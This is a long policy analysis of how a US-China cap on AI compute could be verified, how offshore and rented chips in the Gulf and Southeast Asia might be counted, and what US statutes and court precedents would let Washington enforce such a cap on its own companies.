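All of these methods work best on chips that somebody has declared. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on declared sites and did not detect the secret weapons program of the late 1980s. It later began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole. Satellites would help find the largest undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

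### Checking what the chips are doing

Power meters can show that a data center is busy, but a climate simulation and a training run can use similar amounts of electricity. Software can distinguish them better when the operator cooperates. In one test, a program using measurements such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested such programs on operators who don't cooperate.

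A more thorough approach would account for every chip's time. The operator logs every job its chips run. Inspectors pick some jobs, rerun parts of them on a computer both sides trust, and compare the results. If the results match, the inspectors check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

The answer depends heavily on the compute threshold. At full speed, a cluster of 10,000 H200s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. To rule out such a run in a 30-day month, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the cluster's time. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same cluster more than three years, so a month of unexplained work would be weak evidence of a violation. A high threshold would therefore let inspectors concentrate on a few very large sites, while a low one would require nearly complete records from many smaller ones.

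*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests checking how the chips are wired together, which would require no access to anyone's code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions only need to send out text. An agreement could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones outside them. Inspectors could confirm this by looking at the cables and monitoring the traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more sceptical, because developers are getting better at training models over slow connections.

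The most precise tool would be a meter built into the chip. Developing it might take eighteen months to four years, and replacing enough of the old chips might take another four years. Devices attached to existing chips could arrive sooner. In 2026 the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot system to record the traffic on a rack of H200s and recompute the work, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. The startup Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat such tools.

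Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Inspectors under an agreement signed before then would have to rely on cruder methods. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, argues in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that better tools would let them turn back on. This seems right for a pause with a low threshold. A cap on the stock of chips would not require a shutdown, because inspectors would only have to count the chips.

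### Asking the people who work there

Many people must know about a large AI project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI. That is few enough for inspectors to interview a good share of them, and any of them could report a violation.

Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes both have precedents. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at the sites they visit. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use, but cannot say how well the programmes would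 work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

For the same reason, the method would probably work better in the United States than in China. American engineers change jobs often, talk to journalists and can hire lawyers. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to an American inspector would take a far greater risk, whatever the agreement promised. An American who reported to a Chinese inspector might also get in trouble at home unless Congress had passed a law protecting such reports.

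### Inspectors in one country

Under a China-only cap, inspectors would have no reason to enter American data centers. The United States would be obliged to license chips, and China could check that it did by counting deliveries.

The inspectors in China would most likely be Americans or work for an organisation that Washington trusted. The Bureau of Industry and Security is poorly placed to provide them. Avellar and Grunewald write that its small budget and outdated technology already make it hard for the bureau to carry out its existing checks. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but they think even this would not be enough. They propose that private auditors do much of the work. Their plan is for exported chips, and a cap on China's whole stock would cover far more.

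US inspectors would know the most about the chips sold under the deal, which matter least to the cap. Washington could require location checks on every one of those chips, and it would also have the sales records. It could not require the checks on Huawei's chips, and Huawei would be unlikely to volunteer to have its products report their locations to a foreign government. Yet limiting Huawei's chips is a large part of what Washington would want from a cap.

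Suppose a deal caps China at 20 units of compute. China has bought 10 units of American chips, which inspectors can confirm almost exactly, and it declares 8 units of Chinese ones. If outside estimates of the Chinese chips range from 4 to 16 units, a fourfold spread like that in estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, the total is between 14 and 26, and nobody could tell whether China was complying. Inspectors would have to visit Chinese chip factories, or at least count the Chinese chips in data centers, before a one-sided cap could be worth much to Washington.

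### Inspectors in both countries

A mutual cap would let Chinese or neutral inspectors into American data centers as well. How much they could learn depends on the kind of cap. Under a stock cap, they would see buildings, racks and serial numbers, from which they could work out each cluster's size and layout. Some of that is commercially sensitive, though satellite images and building permits already reveal part of it. Under a training-run threshold, they might need to check code, training data and the record of each run, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

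The worst loss would be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied them would have the model without paying to train it. Since American models are about eight months ahead, a leak in the United States would probably help China more than the reverse. Scher and colleagues admit that the inspections in their draft agreement risk leaking sensitive information. The draft requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential, but this would be hard to enforce against an inspector who had returned to China.

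Military work is a further problem. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that a strict treaty might have to cover even those. They call this a trade-off between transparency and security, because evidence that proves a country is obeying the rules can also make it less safe.

Their main answer is a data center that both governments have inspected down to the hardware, perhaps in a neutral country. A company would send the center encrypted records of its work, and the center would check them and report only whether the company had followed the rules. Nobody has built such a center, and each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the equipment.

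Neutral inspectors would be an easier step. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an international AI inspectorate would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because Americans fear Chinese espionage. It also notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets. AI companies would have at least as much to protect.

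Until the secure tools exist, a mutual stock cap looks much safer for both sides than a mutual training-run threshold, because an inspector who only counts chips never needs to see a model. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on verification, so experts can at least discuss the subject.

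### The inspections Washington volunteered for

The United States has faced a complaint about one-sided inspections before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under negotiation in 1967, would require only countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and learn their trade secrets while American competitors worked undisturbed. By late 1967 their objection had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a State Department publication containing the agreement's text and history.

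On December 2, 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was asking no country "to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves" (quoted in Carter, 1978, *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*). He offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance.

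The two sides signed the formal agreement in 1977, the Senate approved it unanimously in July 1980, and it took effect that December, thirteen years after Johnson's speech.

Its terms were generous to the United States. Washington alone decides which sites are eligible for inspection, and the IAEA chooses among them. Washington can remove a site if it becomes involved in national security work, and can move nuclear material from an eligible site to an ineligible one. The agreement does not limit what the United States may do with the material. But where the IAEA inspects, it must use the same procedures as in similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons, and it must not favour one American company over another. Inspectors can examine especially sensitive designs on American premises without taking copies away.

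The IAEA would have had to double its inspection budget to inspect every eligible American and British site, because there were about as many of them as in all the non-nuclear countries combined. Australia proposed concentrating on plants with advanced designs and those that mattered to international competition, and the others agreed. In 1981 the IAEA picked two power reactors and a fuel factory from a list of more than 200 American sites. From 1983 to 1985 its inspectors also made unannounced visits to an American centrifuge plant. By 2020 the list had nearly 300 sites, but the IAEA had selected only about 20 of them since 1980 and was inspecting just one, a storage vault in South Carolina (*IAEA Safeguards*, from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator). Other countries with nuclear weapons accept similar inspections. In 2019 the IAEA's list of safeguarded sites in China included a power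 reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace.

Washington could do something similar under a China-only cap. It could list civilian data centers and let neutral inspectors choose a few to inspect each year, using the same procedures as in China. There would be no American limit to enforce, but Chinese officials could say that foreigners also inspect American sites, and American companies would bear some of the same inconvenience as their Chinese competitors.

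The offer would address only part of China's complaint. Japan and the Europeans mainly feared a commercial disadvantage, and inspecting their competitors addressed that fairly directly. China would also object to the cap itself, which inspections in the United States would leave in place. China also could not have the same national security exemption, because a cap on its whole stock would mean little if chips stopped counting once they moved to a military site.

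The exemption might also be harder to apply to American data centers than to nuclear plants. Power reactors and weapons plants are separate facilities, but a single data center can serve banks, hospitals and the Pentagon. If Washington exempted every site that did any military work, it might exclude the large clusters that Chinese negotiators would most want inspected.

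## Would American data centers in the Gulf and elsewhere abroad count?

A count of every AI chip in the United States and China would miss offshore compute, meaning chips that a country's firms own or use outside its territory. The Persian Gulf may soon have a very large amount of it. Companies could easily get around a cap that ignored offshore compute, but including it would require a rule for which country each chip counts toward, and the choice of rule changes the totals a good deal.

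### The Gulf projects

In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Five gigawatts could run about five million H100s, and the world has about 20 million advanced AI chips today. The finished campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE uses now (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

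Little of the planned UAE data center project exists yet. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, will have one gigawatt of capacity, and its first 200 megawatts are due this year, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Sources told Reuters that the Emirati government will now probably spread the rest of the project over several sites and may build some of it underground. G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

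Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than six gigawatts, the Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* reported in September. Six gigawatts would cost $180 billion at Stargate UAE's price, and Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion, so its target is more of an ambition than a forecast.

Washington's first chip licenses were modest by comparison. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Even if each chip needs twice the power of an H100, 35,000 would use only about 70 of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

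In July 2026 Washington went much further for the UAE. The Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, no longer need a licence for AI chips (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department gave the UAE's help against Iran as one reason. It also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it unclear what the United States got in return.

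It is also unclear how much of the Abu Dhabi campus will be American. In 2025 the US and UAE governments described its compute as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies that run the biggest cloud data centers. The wording doesn't specify a percentage for American companies, and an approved provider could be Emirati.

### Three ways to count

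Suppose American firms own and use 60 units of compute at home and 10 in the Gulf. Chinese firms own and use 7 units at home and rent 3 abroad from American-owned providers. These invented figures are the earlier totals of 70 and 10, divided by location.

| Rule | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Chips inside each country | 60 | 7 | 8.6:1 |
| Owner | Chips each country's firms own | 73 | 7 | 10.4:1 |
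| User | Chips each country's firms use | 70 | 10 | 7:1 |
| Mixed | American chips by location, Chinese chips by user | 60 | 10 | 6:1 |

Counting by location leaves out the 10 units that American firms use in the Gulf and the 3 that Chinese firms rent. Counting by owner adds the 3 rented units to the American total, even though Chinese engineers decide what they compute.

Americans already use the mixed rule, which compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Moolenaar's SCALE Act would count this way, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of US technology controls, does too. The rule makes sense for someone worried about Chinese access to chips, but it makes the American lead look smaller than it is, and the error will grow as American companies fill data centers in the Gulf.

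In a negotiation, each government would want the counting rule that gave it more room. Suppose a ratio cap let China have a fifth of whatever the United States has. Counting by owner, China's limit would be 14.6 units and it would be using 7, leaving room for 7.6 more. Counting by user, its limit would be 14 and it would be using 10, leaving room for 4. Under the mixed rule, its limit would be 12, leaving room for only 2. A government that got the ratio it wanted might therefore still gain little if it lost the argument over counting.

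### What companies would move

Now suppose that neither country may have more than 50 units.

If the deal counted by location, American firms would be 10 units over. They could ship 10 units to Abu Dhabi, keep using all 70, and comply. Chinese firms could also go abroad, but less easily, because they would need Washington's permission to rent large numbers of American chips or would have to build foreign data centers with Huawei chips. A location rule would therefore favour the Americans, even though it sounds neutral. It would also make little sense as a safety measure, since American companies would be training the same models in data centers more exposed to Iranian missiles.

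If Washington offers China remote access as chip relief, a location rule would also leave that access outside the cap. Under a one-sided cap of 20 units, China could hold 20 at home and rent another 30 in Malaysia.

Under a count by owner, American firms would be 23 units over the limit. They could sell 23 units to an Emirati investor such as MGX and immediately rent them back. They would probably also drop their Chinese customers, because the 3 units those customers rent would count against the American limit. Ownership can also be hard to establish. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, and if it owned the 10 units there, the count would become 63 to 7, although American firms would be using the same chips. The UAE has promised to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. A rule that attributed a data center to its majority owner would give investors a reason to buy 51% of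 an American one.

Of the three methods, only counting by user would force American firms to give up 20 units. Companies would then have a reason to hide who the user was, for example by renting through a firm in another country. The deal would also have to define a user. If a Brazilian bank sends questions to an American model running in Abu Dhabi, it makes sense to treat the American developer as the user, because it chooses what the chips run. Otherwise companies could count most of their compute as their customers'.

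Timing also matters because companies can rent chips by the hour. An average of three units over a year could mean 36 units for one month, which might be long enough for a very large training run. A user rule would need to limit peak use as well as the average.

Chinese negotiators could reasonably object to counting rented chips at full value. A provider can cut off a foreign customer in a day, so a rented chip is worth less to China than one it owns.

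Negotiators could combine the tests, so that a chip counts towards a country if it is located there or if one of that country's firms owns or uses it. The totals in the example would be 73 and 10, with the 3 rented units counted twice. A country could then not lower its total by moving chips abroad or by selling them and renting them back. The double counting would still give American providers a reason to turn away Chinese customers, but negotiators could exempt rentals that both governments had agreed to. This version seems the most robust, but it would also need the most information about other people's data centers.

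### How Washington already treats rented chips

Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not cover rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer who couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

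US export controls already took ownership into account. The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the providers that owned the rented chips were usually not Chinese.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, "wherever located", that will give a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will review applications case by case. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule,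 according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is about 760 H200s. A Chinese company renting just under that amount could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days at full speed, and one the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about six and a half weeks. So the rule still allows rentals big enough for substantial training runs. A developer might also stay under the limit at several data centers at once, but the Bureau adds up the compute of "linked" data centers, meaning ones that share work over a network as if they were a single site. Separate sites are harder to use for one large training run.

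Under the rule, a data center that buys chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later starts renting a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. Data centers that were already doing so have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Location still matters in one part of the rule. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials think the risk of diversion to China is too high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule therefore treats a US company's data center in Malaysia as American, but it treats chips that a Chinese firm rents in the same country as a concern about China.

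In talks about a mutual cap, a Chinese negotiator could argue that if Washington cares about the 3 units Chinese firms use in Malaysia, it can hardly dismiss the 10 units American firms use in Abu Dhabi as an Emirati matter.

The rule restricts exports and transfers abroad but does not provide a way to count compute, and it does not appear to stop a Chinese firm from renting chips that never leave the United States. In a Rhodium Group scenario where Trump makes a deal that sends Chinese demand to big American cloud companies, the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms falls from 7:1 in 2027 to 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes. If Washington instead strictly enforced its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the 2027 ratio would be 12:1 instead of 6:1. These scenarios depend on guesses about smuggling,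 but they suggest that offshore and rented chips are too large a share of China's compute to leave out of a cap.

Enforcement will depend a lot on the providers, who must find out who their customers are and who owns them. These checks have not always worked. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, to the Entity List, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia.

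### Would the host countries have to join?

If the deal counted chips by location, the countries hosting American data centers could stay out of it, because chips there would count toward neither the US nor the Chinese total. If it counted them by owner or user, inspectors would have to check chips in the UAE, Malaysia and elsewhere, and would need those governments' consent to enter.

A host country can consent to inspections without joining the deal. When Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in Western Europe under the INF Treaty, the host governments had signed a separate agreement to let them in, without becoming parties to the treaty. The UAE could do the same for data centers that American companies use.

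Asking the UAE to admit Chinese inspectors would be delicate. The UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, so Washington would have to invite Chinese officials into a project whose terms were meant to keep China out. Reuters reports that the Stargate UAE site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Emirati officials are also considering putting facilities with the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains, where satellites would be of little help. Neutral inspectors would probably be easier for everyone to accept.

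Washington could put pressure on reluctant hosts. In the November rule, it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Singapore was reviewing the rule a day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Washington has just given up its simplest way to pressure the UAE. When G42 needed licences, US officials could have made inspections a condition of each one. Now they would first have to reverse the July rule, which would offend a government that had helped the United States in a war.

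### When the hosts buy chips for themselves

None of the three counting rules covers chips that an Emirati company owns and uses in the Emirates. Suppose G42 bought 15 units for its own models. The UAE would then have more compute than China does in the example, and neither cap would count it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Chinese officials might well see its chips as an American reserve. American officials might worry that the UAE would one day restore its ties with China, as Washington's own policy towards the UAE has changed twice in two years.

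One option is to give the host countries their own caps. The UAE would have good reason to refuse, since it is building data centers to depend less on oil and hasn't been racing towards superintelligence. It could reasonably ask why it should be limited to a few units when the United States is allowed 50.

Negotiators could instead count chips sold to a country outside the deal towards the selling country's total. G42's 15 units would then raise the American total from 73 to 88, and Huawei's exports would count towards China's. Washington would have to ration Nvidia's foreign sales to stay under its own cap, and the company would lobby hard against it. But Beijing would no longer have to worry that the United States was keeping compute in friendly countries, and neither government would need the UAE's signature.

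Leaving the host countries out might be tolerable for a few years under a stock cap, because their stocks are still small, but it would be a mistake from the start under a training-run threshold. If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE ran 200,000 H100s at full speed, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, in under an hour and a half. They would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals for an international agreement, in about two months.

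## How could the United States make its own companies obey a cap?

A mutual cap would require the United States to limit computing power that its government mostly doesn't own. El Capitan, one of the government's largest supercomputers, has about 44,000 processors suited to AI, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own millions between them. A China-only cap would largely avoid this problem, because the American side of the deal would be to grant export licences, which the Commerce Department can already do.

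A president's signature on a mutual cap would not bind the companies. The Supreme Court explained why in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Police had never told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must review his case and those of fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that Texas could ignore both the ruling and the president, because Congress had passed no law to carry out the treaty obligation. Texas executed Medellín that August, which violated the United States' obligation to Mexico but not American law.

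A few treaties bind people directly, if the text makes that clear. But a compute cap would need to be backed by fines or prison sentences, and American courts have generally held that only Congress can create crimes. So to enforce a mutual cap, a president would need either a new statute or an existing one that gave him enough power.

### What the existing statutes reach

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) reviews the laws that might let the federal government track and license advanced AI. It identifies the most promising as the Defense Production Act, the export rules, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. But the Institute for Law & AI, which published the memo, thinks a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".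 A cap would demand more of companies than tracking or licensing does.

The Export Control Reform Act, the basis of the chip controls, is permanent law and clearly in force, but it covers only what leaves the country or goes to foreigners. In the earlier example, American firms used 60 units at home and 10 in the Gulf. The Commerce Department could limit the 10 in the Gulf by refusing licences, once it had withdrawn the exemption it gave the United Arab Emirates in July, but it could not directly limit the 60 at home.

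Officials have stretched the law further by using it as a threat. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced the company to take them off the market. Presumably Anthropic could not reliably keep foreigners out of a public service. The White House had also just set up a "voluntary" review of new models before their release. A law firm's article, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), describes this review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Shivaram (2026) reported for NPR, in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*, that the legal authority to suspend a model was unclear.

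A company that keeps a model to itself and uses it only to build the next one exports nothing. Threatening companies is also a poor way to keep a promise to another government. The administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary review in August and then declined to publish it, so Chinese negotiators could not read what American companies had agreed to.

IEEPA is also in force. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that is wholly or largely foreign block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Trump used it for most of his tariffs until February 20, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that it authorised none of them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to tax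 it.

The ruling may have left the president a way to limit compute by restricting imports. The dissenting justices said nobody in the case disputed the president's power to impose quotas or complete embargoes on imports, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. If American companies imported 30 units a year and the cap left room for 30 more, a president could in theory allow one more year of imports and then ban them.

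This would be a very strange use of the law, because the president would have to declare that chips American companies want to buy from a friendly supplier threaten the country. The embargo would not cover chips already installed, so it could not stop anyone from using them for a forbidden training run, and it might not cover chips that TSMC makes in Arizona. The Supreme Court has ruled that the word "regulate" in the law does not authorize tariffs, so it is unlikely to rule that the word authorizes a limit on data centers in Virginia.

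The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest, because it was written for domestic industry. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and do that work first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I also lets him allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and another part of the Act lets officials demand information from companies.

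President Biden used that last power in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 told companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and any cluster that could do 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H200s. Companies could still train models of any size as long as they told the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the detailed rule. He didn't need a vote because an executive order is not a statute, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in a commentary on a later order.

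A cap that relied on the Act could lapse with it. As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but most of it will lapse on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. The original date was September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it as part of a stopgap spending law, which passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate bill would extend the Act by five years. Congress usually renews it, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last forty years, one of them in late 2025.

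Using the Defense Production Act to hold an industry back would also reverse the Act's normal purpose. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has recently spent the Act's money on a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and on upgrades to coal-fired power plants.

There is one precedent for using allocation powers to shut down an activity, but it predates the Defense Production Act. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered inessential to close, so that their miners and machinery could go to more useful mines. A president's lawyers might argue that he could likewise allocate chips away from very large training runs. But the Board wanted those miners for war production, whereas a cap would mostly leave chips unbought. The Act also requires the president to find that a material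 is scarce and essential to defence before he controls its general distribution to civilians.

### Could a president order it anyway?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order*, a newsletter for lawyers, summarises the ruling as saying that a president may not take such action at home unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress, and later courts have treated that opinion as the main guide on presidential power.

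A president who ordered AI companies to stop building because of a deal with China, without a statute authorizing the order, would be in much the same position as Truman. The president's position might be worse, since Truman acted during a war.

The best argument for the president comes from *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States had agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to a special tribunal. An engineering firm that Iran owed money objected, but the Court let the president suspend its lawsuit without a new statute. So the president can sometimes carry out an agreement with a foreign government against an American company's interests without a vote in Congress. But the Court said its decision was narrow and relied on a long history, accepted by Congress, of presidents settling claims against other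 countries. Presidents have no such history of limiting how many computers companies may own.

### Two statutes to copy

Bullock and colleagues rank the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act and the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising existing powers for regulating AI. The two acts are more useful as models for a new law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, and Congress passed the Implementation Act eighteen months later. The act makes violating the convention's bans a crime under American law. It also requires private plants that handle certain chemicals to report on them and admit international inspectors, who are escorted by American officials. If an owner refuses an inspection, the officials can ask a judge for a warrant.

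Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A company can sue the US government if an inspector damages its property or leaks its secrets. Similar protections could reassure AI companies that are worried about their model weights, although a court would struggle to value a stolen frontier model, and no payment would get it back.

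The president's veto does little harm in a chemical weapons treaty, because few American companies want to make poison gas. Beijing would object to such a veto in a compute cap, as it would to the national security exemption in the American agreement with the IAEA.

A compute statute should say exactly which chips, clusters and training runs it covers, because courts may refuse to apply unclear language broadly. Under the Act, federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond with using a chemical weapon after she spread irritant chemicals on the car door, letterbox and door knob of a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband. The victim got a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to reach such a local crime.

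The Atomic Energy Act gives the government much more day-to-day control. From 1946 the federal government alone could own reactors and their fuel. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, but only with a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now issues. The commission keeps inspectors at every nuclear power station and can shut a reactor down. In March 1979 it ordered five to close because their owners might have miscalculated whether the pipes would survive an earthquake.

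Congress could require a licence to run any computing cluster above a certain size. Each licence would limit the cluster's compute, and officials would keep the licensed total within the national cap. Licences could also forbid training runs above a threshold and require owners to let inspectors in.

Congress would still have to decide who gets the remaining room under the cap. Suppose the cap is 100 units and American companies already hold 70. Dividing the other 30 by current share would favour the largest companies and give a newcomer nothing. An auction would raise money and let newcomers in. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 are a good precedent. They capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and let the owners trade allowances. Under the amendments, an allowance is not a property right, so Congress could lower the cap later without compensating the holders.

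### What companies could say in court

Companies would probably argue first that the cap takes their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair payment. Under past rulings, Congress has a good deal of room to limit how owners use their chips, as long as it leaves the chips in their hands. The gold mine owners sued over the 1942 order, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had only stopped them from mining and had not taken possession. When the government did take possession of a coal mine during the war, to avoid a strike, the Court made it pay the owner's losses. In 2015 the Court applied the same distinction to movable goods, ruling that the government could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop without paying.

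A cap set above what companies already own would therefore be fairly safe. An equal cap of 50 units would be riskier, because companies holding 70 would have to get rid of 20. If a law made them surrender a million H100s, compensation would be about $31 billion at 2025 prices. Ordering them to switch the chips off might cost the government nothing, but they would sue, and the case could take longer than the chips would last.

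Inspections raise a similar issue. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by making them admit union organisers, but said that governments may usually require access as a condition of a licence. That is another reason to copy the nuclear law. Nobody knows how the Court would treat an inspector who worked for a foreign government.

*Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines other lawsuits that American limits on AI development could provoke, on grounds of free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It warns that rules requiring official approval may raise questions of due process (fair procedure). A stock cap looks fairly safe on free speech, since buying a chip expresses very little. Limits on publishing research or releasing a model's weights would be easier to challenge on those grounds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research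 into better algorithms, so it would be harder to defend in American courts than a plain limit on chips.

Under administrative law, a cap would be vulnerable mainly if it rested on a vague statute. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, so an agency that derived a 10²⁴ FLOP limit from a general duty to keep AI safe could easily lose. Congress could avoid this by writing the limit into the statute, or by plainly telling the agency to set it and to lower it as algorithms improve.

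### What Congress and the companies have proposed

None of the main proposals in Washington would create a compute cap. Amodei's November outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Michael Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that, under this outline, a government agency could block a training run inside a company as well as a release, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He calls this close to a licence to train.

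In September Amodei suggested two ways to set the pace of AI development. The government could limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could block models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh notes that the choice matters to chip makers, since a compute cap would directly reduce demand for their products.

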